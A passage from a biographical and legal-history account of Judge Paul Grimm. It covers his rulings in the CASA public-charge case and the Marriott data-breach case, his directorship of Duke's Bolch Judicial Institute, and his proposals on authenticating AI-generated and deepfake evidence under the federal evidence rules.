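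CASA de Maryland, an immigrant rights organization, and two of its members sued. On October 14, the day before the rule was to take effect, Grimm blocked it nationwide while the case continued. Three other federal judges had issued orders against it on October 11. In *CASA de Maryland, Inc. v. Trump* (2019), Grimm concluded that the department had probably misread the law. Dictionaries from 1828 and 1886 defined a "charge" as a person committed to another's care. The 1882 law that introduced the phrase had also set up a fund to help immigrants in distress, which made little sense if Congress regarded anyone who needed temporary help as a public charge. He noted that under the new rule, receiving about $1,500 in food stamps over three years could be grounds for denying someone a green card.

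The Fourth Circuit suspended his order in December 2019, and a panel reversed it in August 2020 by two votes to one. The majority thought that the department's definition was permissible and that a nationwide order went too far. That same week, the federal appeals court in New York upheld a similar order against the rule but limited it to three states, Courthouse News reported. The full Fourth Circuit then agreed to rehear the Maryland case, which vacated the panel's decision, according to CAIR Coalition's *CASA de Maryland, Inc. v. Trump*. The Biden administration abandoned the rule in March 2021 and dropped the appeal before the full court ruled, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Casa de Maryland v. Trump* records. The appeal therefore ended without a final decision on Grimm's reading of the statute. His nationwide injunction would be harder to defend now, because in 2025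 the Supreme Court held, in another case involving CASA, that federal judges probably lack the power to issue such orders.

In 2018 Marriott announced that hackers had entered the reservation database of Starwood, a hotel chain it had bought two years earlier. The breach affected about 133.7 million guest records. Guests sued around the country, and a judicial panel sent the cases to Maryland, where Grimm handled them together. In 2022 he allowed many of the claims to proceed as class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group.

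Members of Starwood's loyalty program had agreed to handle disputes "individually without any class action." The guests leading the lawsuit were all members, so Marriott argued that they could not represent guests who had never accepted those terms. Grimm responded by limiting the classes against Marriott to members, all of whom had apparently given up the right to take part in a class action. He postponed deciding the waiver's effect and suggested in a footnote that Marriott might have lost the defense by not raising it properly.

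In August 2023, after Grimm had retired, the Fourth Circuit vacated his order. It held that a judge must deal with such a waiver before certifying a class, "usually as the first order of business," quoted in Inside Class Actions' *Fourth Circuit Holds That the Enforceability of Arbitration Agreements Containing Class Waivers* (2023). Another judge then reinstated the classes, and Marriott appealed again. In *Maldini v. Marriott International, Inc* (2025), Judge Pamela Harris wrote for a unanimous panel that Marriott had properly raised the defense and that the waiver was valid. This was the clearest of the three defeats. Deciding the waiver first might have spared both sides several years of litigation over classes that could not be certified.

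Grimm took senior status, a form of semi-retirement for federal judges, on December 11, 2022, and retired on December 30, according to the Federal Judicial Center. He had completed ten years as a district judge days earlier. A judge of 70 or older needs at least ten years of service to retire on full salary, which may explain the timing.

### Director of the Bolch Judicial Institute

Duke announced in May 2022 that Grimm would become director of its Bolch Judicial Institute. He started on January 1, 2023, and joined the law faculty as a professor of the practice. Carl Bolch Jr., chairman of the convenience store company RaceTrac, and his wife, Susan Bass Bolch, founded the institute in 2018 with a $10 million gift. It runs the master's program for sitting judges that Grimm had attended, publishes the journal *Judicature*, holds conferences, and awards an annual prize for work on the rule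 of law.

Grimm succeeded the institute's first director, David Levi, a former federal judge and former dean of Duke Law School. Jack Knight, who led the search, said the committee was especially impressed by Grimm's enthusiasm and his ideas for the institute. The school's dean, Kerry Abrams, valued his combination of judicial experience and scholarship. Rosenthal, who sat on the institute's advisory board and had worked with Grimm for more than 20 years, told the institute that he had been among the very few who understood e-discovery in its early days.

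As director, Grimm became a public advocate for judges under attack. In October 2023 a gunman killed Andrew Wilkinson, a Maryland state judge, in his driveway, and news reports focused on a man whose custody case Wilkinson had heard. Days later, Grimm argued in Bloomberg Law that lawyers have a duty to defend the judiciary. Michael Berman quotes the article at length in *Judge Paul Grimm*. Grimm cited more than 4,500 threats against judges in 2021, a figure from the U.S. Marshals Service, which protects federal courts. He argued that courts depend on people's willingness to obey their orders, that unanswered false attacks weaken this willingness, and that lawyers must respond because most judges do not answer criticism themselves.

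He asked lawyers to answer only criticism that is materially inaccurate, misrepresents a judge or the legal system, or seriously harms the administration of justice. The first two tests are fairly clear, but the third is riskier because an accurate account of a bad ruling might also damage confidence in a court. Lawyers who treated such an account as an attack would look as if they were protecting a fellow member of their profession.

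Grimm turned the idea into an institute program called "Defending the Judiciary." In late 2024 the institute held a conference where judges and leaders of national bar organizations discussed online threats and disinformation, legislation to protect judges, and teaching the public what courts do, according to the Bolch Judicial Institute (2025). The institute's *News & Events* notes that Reuters quoted Grimm and Levi in a May 2025 report on a surge in threats against federal judges who had ruled against the Trump administration. Around the same time, Grimm publicly retook his attorney's oath to mark Law Day.

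During his term, RaceTrac pledged to match up to $10 million that the institute raises for its endowment, in honor of the Bolches. Grimm also taught Duke students and lectured to lawyers and judges in the United States and abroad on evidence, e-discovery and artificial intelligence. Jake McAuliffe, a student in a course Grimm co-taught, called it challenging and said Grimm made students think about how their legal theories would affect people who come to court for justice.

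On February 18, 2025, Duke announced that Grimm would leave when his term ended that December. Grimm (2025), in *A Note from Paul W. Grimm*, gave personal reasons for leaving and promised the institute's board that he would stay involved as much as he could. Duke chose Kimberly Mueller, a federal judge in California, to succeed him after she retired from the bench in January 2026. Like Grimm, she had been a magistrate judge, for nearly eight years, and a district judge, for 15, and she had just completed the same Duke master's degree, according to Judicature. She had also worked on "Defending the Judiciary" as a member of the institute's leadership council.

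Public records show Grimm taking up only one formal post in 2026, a seat on the Maryland Supreme Court's rules committee. He is again helping to draft court procedure, this time for a state.

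## From digital evidence to AI evidence, 2013 to 2026

Grimm kept writing about digital evidence after he became a district judge. In *Authentication of Social Media Evidence* (2013), Grimm, Lisa Bergstrom and Melissa O'Toole-Loureiro criticized *Griffin* and similar rulings that excluded posts because someone else might have written them. They argued that such doubt is normally for the jury to resolve under Rule 901's lenient test.

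*Authenticating Digital Evidence* (2017), which Grimm wrote with the trial lawyer Gregory Joseph and the Fordham law professor Daniel Capra, applied the same lenient test to emails, text messages, web pages and social media. Since 1996, Capra has been the reporter of the federal committee that drafts evidence rules, researching and writing its proposals (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). A few years after the article, he and Grimm disagreed about how to change the test for AI.

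### Validity and reliability

Grimm was still a judge when he published *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (2021) with Maura Grossman, a lawyer and researcher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist there. Like *Lorraine*, it is a long guide to a subject that no court had yet covered thoroughly. It explains how AI systems work and then the rules for deciding whether a jury may see their output.

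The article tells judges to check a system's validity, meaning whether it measures what it claims to measure, and its reliability, meaning whether it does so consistently. Suppose two programs use security footage to estimate the speed of a car that was going 40 miles per hour. The first program analyzes the clip five times and gives 52 every time, so it is consistent but wrong. The second gives 28, 52, 40, 33 and 47, which average to the correct speed, but a party who ran it only once could have brought any of those numbers to court.

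Both qualities depend on how people use the system. A program that does well on daytime highway footage may fail on a dark street in the rain. Grimm, Grossman and Cormack warned about "function creep", the use of a system for a purpose its makers never tested. They also warned about biased training data, weak testing, and systems whose workings nobody can explain.

ChatGPT came out a year later, and *The GPTJudge* (2023), by Grossman, Grimm, Daniel Brown and Molly Xu, turned to generative AI, which produces new text, images and sound. A party could now cheaply fake a recorded conversation, or dismiss a real one as fake. The article warned that both sides might have to hire forensic experts and that jurors might be unable to tell the difference. *Deepfakes in Court* (2024), by Dalal, Grimm, Grossman and colleagues, urged judges in national security cases to deal early with disputes over whether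 evidence is fake. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) treated known AI output and suspected fakes separately.

### Three problems and two proposed rules

By 2026 Grimm and Grossman were telling the committee that AI raised three problems. The first is how to authenticate evidence that both sides agree came from AI, such as the speed estimate. The second is what to do when one side offers a recording as genuine and the other calls it a deepfake. The third is how good AI output must be before a jury sees it and what kind of witness can vouch for it.

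For acknowledged AI evidence, they proposed to change Rule 901(b)(9). The rule now lets a party authenticate the product of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result." They would replace "accurate" with "valid and reliable." A party who acknowledges that AI produced an item would also have to describe the training data and the software, and show that they gave valid and reliable results "in this instance." A party relying on the speed program would therefore have to show that it worked on this clip, even if it had scored well on the manufacturer's tests.

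Capra objected that "reliable" in Rule 702, the rule on experts, already covers validity, so using "valid" and "reliable" in one rule and only "reliable" in the other could confuse people. The new wording would also apply to every process or system, including those that don't involve AI. And he thought it didn't belong in Rule 901, because authentication is an easy test to pass and the worry about AI output, as with expert testimony, is that it may be wrong. At the committee's November 2025 meeting he cited an article by the evidence scholar Ed Imwinkelried that took the same view.

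Grimm and Grossman have conceded much of this. In January 2026 they wrote that they read "reliability" as including validity, and that Rule 702 was well suited to judging AI output. They still want a separate rule on authentication. Capra seems right about where the main test belongs. But Grimm's two words are useful in practice, because a lawyer who reads only "reliable" may settle for proof that a program is consistent.

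They proposed a new Rule 901(c) to address deepfakes. Under the first version, the opponent would have to persuade the judge that an electronic item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The item would then be admissible only if the proponent showed that its value as evidence "outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the opponent. This reverses the balance in Rule 403, which favors admission.

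Grimm and Grossman wanted the reversal because they doubted that jurors could put a vivid recording out of their minds, even one they came to suspect was fake. Currently, when each side has a plausible case about whether a recording is real, the judge must leave the question to the jurors, who hear the recording while they decide.

Critics replied that the threshold for the opponent was too high. A man confronted with a fake recording of his own voice might never get to examine the phone that supposedly made it, yet he would have to prove the forgery to the judge before getting any extra protection. The other side needed only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording authentic. Grimm and Grossman accepted the criticism and lowered the threshold. Their revised version keeps the balancing test but requires the opponent to show only that a jury could reasonably find that AI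 had fabricated or altered the item.

### One recording, three tests

The committee wrote its own Rule 901(c) instead. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, the New York federal judge Jesse Furman (2026), sets out a working draft with two steps and no balancing. The opponent must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated at least part of the item. The proponent must then persuade the judge that the item is "more likely than not authentic."

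A Virginia case shows how much the choice matters. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), the plaintiff asked a federal court to enforce a settlement agreement and offered a recording of a phone call. The defendant denied being the speaker and called the recording a deepfake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules noted that, after a hearing, the judge found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it.

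Suppose the defendant also produces phone records showing no call that day and a report by an audio expert who found signs of a cloned voice. The plaintiff has only the witness and says the phone is lost. The result would depend on the rule and on how likely the judge thinks it is that the recording is fake.

| Rule | Judge sees a 60% chance of a fake | Judge sees a 40% chance of a fake |
|---|---|---|
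| Present Rule 901 | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |
| Grimm and Grossman's first 901(c) | Judge weighs value against prejudice | Jury hears it |
| Their revised 901(c) | Judge weighs value against prejudice | Judge weighs value against prejudice |
| Committee's draft 901(c) | Judge excludes it | Jury hears it |

Under the present rule, the witness is enough to get the recording admitted, and the defendant's records and expert can only help persuade the jury that it is fake. Under both of Grimm and Grossman's versions, the judge may have to weigh a recording that would be very valuable if genuine and very damaging if fake, and two sensible judges could easily disagree about whether to admit it.

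Capra objected mainly to this balancing. The first version could let a jury hear a recording that the judge has found is probably fake, and it is hard to see why a jury should. The revised version also has the opposite fault, because it could let a judge exclude a recording that is probably genuine. Grimm and Grossman defended balancing as a way to keep doubtful but powerful recordings from jurors. It could also help when someone has altered only a minor part of a recording. But the committee's second step protects jurors too, and its result is easier to predict.

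The two sides agree that merely alleging that evidence is a deepfake should have no effect. In a 2024 article, Capra wrote that such a claim "has to be a nonevent." They differ on how much electronic evidence a new rule should cover. Grimm and Grossman's first version covered all of it, whether or not AI was involved. Capra has resisted extending a rule beyond generative AI, partly because a broader rule would unsettle the law on social media posts.

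The committee's draft also has a weak point in its first step. At the May 2026 meeting, Furman suggested that a defendant might satisfy that step with a sworn statement that he was not the person in a video. If so, almost anyone willing to swear to it could force the other side to prove its evidence genuine. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department had the opposite concern, asking how an opponent could ever make the showing if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that there are other signs, such as which device a file came from.

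Shapiro also doubted that judges would be any better than jurors at spotting fakes. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier write that the rules assume people can distinguish genuine from synthetic media, or at least recognize when they cannot. If that assumption is wrong, giving the decision to the judge will help mainly when there is other evidence to examine, such as the phone records in the example.

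### Rule 707 and Grimm's letter

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 for evidence that a party acknowledges came from AI. An expert who relies on AI already has to satisfy Rule 702. But a police technician might run a facial recognition search and report the match without knowing how the program works, and it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to such a witness. Under the version of Rule 707 published for comment in August 2025, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness. The proposed rule exempted "simple scientific instruments."

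The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline in February 2026. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it, according to Furman. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Others said the rule was premature, or that it would encourage parties to do without experts.

Grimm and Grossman responded to the criticism by writing to the committee on January 25 in support of the rule. Grimm drew on his time as a judge, when he had often seen parties call a witness who was trained to use a technical system but knew nothing about its development, testing or error rate. Rule 707 would stop a party from getting around Rule 702 in this way. It would also apply when a party offered AI output with a written certificate instead of a live witness, as the rules have allowed for some machine-produced records since 2017.

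They did not expect a separate hearing on AI in every case. Judges could order the parties to disclose AI evidence early, allow discovery about it and hear any challenge before trial, much as Grimm had long recommended for e-discovery. This approach would work best where both sides can afford someone who understands the system.

They accepted that the critics had a point about the wording. As a model, they offered a 1998 Maryland rule that covers computer-generated depictions of events and conclusions reached by a computer program, but not ordinary digital photographs, word-processed documents or business records. They did not want the committee to copy the whole rule, and thought that simply saying "artificial intelligence" would be clearest.

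The committee made that change in May 2026. It also dropped the exemption for simple instruments, required advance notice, and wrote Rule 702's standards into the text. Under the revised draft, a party will "ordinarily" need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. This would solve much of Grimm's problem of the unqualified witness, though many others had asked for similar changes and nothing shows that his letter was decisive.

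The Justice Department still opposed Rule 707 in any form. Shapiro said parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing it. She did not object to software that simply copies a phone's contents, but thought an AI tool that infers relationships from those contents is doing an expert's work.

### The judges' survey and the delay

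To find out how common deepfake disputes were, the committee asked the Federal Judicial Center to survey federal trial judges. The survey ran from January 15 to January 30, 2026, and 931 judges, or 45 percent, responded. Only 15 said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake, and ten of those 15 had seen it happen once.

Those numbers suggest that such challenges were still rare in federal court, but they are a poor measure of how many deepfakes there were. The survey counted only challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody suspected, and some of the challenges it counted may have been to genuine items. It left out state courts, where Furman thought the problem might appear first, for instance in family cases. More than half the judges did not respond, and their experiences may have been different.

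The researchers could trace only four of the cases. One turned out to be about a zoomed-in clip. In another, an informant in Texas had given the government false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. Prosecutors dropped that case without explanation, and the details came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

Fifty-five percent of the judges who gave an opinion and had never encountered a challenge wanted new rules on deepfakes, compared with five of the 15 who had encountered one. That might mean that existing rules work well enough in practice, but 15 judges are too few to show it.

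State cases gave Capra better examples. In 2025 a California judge dismissed a housing lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake videos of a witness. The fakes were crude, and the judge said the court lacked the time, money and expertise to check the plaintiffs' other exhibits. In February 2026 New York's highest court voted four to three to reject videos that appeared to show the sexual abuse of a child. The majority was concerned that a technically skilled person who had custody of the videos might have faked them. The dissenters objected that nobody had offered evidence of fakery, and one of them praised the committee's draft. The majority's reasoning resembles the approach in *Griffin* that Grimm had criticized in 2013.

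Capra had once thought a deepfake rule would rarely be needed. By April 2026 he was arguing that there were good reasons to publish one, though he had rejected Grimm's wording. Some committee members disagreed, saying that courts had always dealt with forgeries and that offering a deepfake as evidence was already a crime. Professor Ed Cheng argued in an essay that jurors would learn to trust recordings less. Capra replied that deepfakes would fool many jurors in the meantime.

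On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance either rule and kept both drafts for a conference with technical experts and trial lawyers that fall. Even if it had published Rule 901(c) that summer, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028, and waiting was likely to add another year.

The symposium took place in October, but it is unclear whether Grimm spoke there. That month, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to tell what is genuine, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported.

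Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the existing rules are mostly adequate for AI evidence, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He sees a gap when a non-expert witness repeats what AI concluded, for example a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Rule 707 was meant to fill this gap, but Bellin looks to the hearsay rule instead. Grimm had written in *Lorraine* that a record made entirely by a machine cannot be hearsay, and the committee also doubts that the hearsay rule applies to AI output.

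Bellin wrote that the federal proposal "did not survive" public comment. This was premature, since the committee had revised the rule and kept it under study, but it may turn out to be right. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The obstacles it listed included the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Grimm and Grossman had told the committee in January that it didn't need to "agonize" over the definition, because it already had plenty to choose from.
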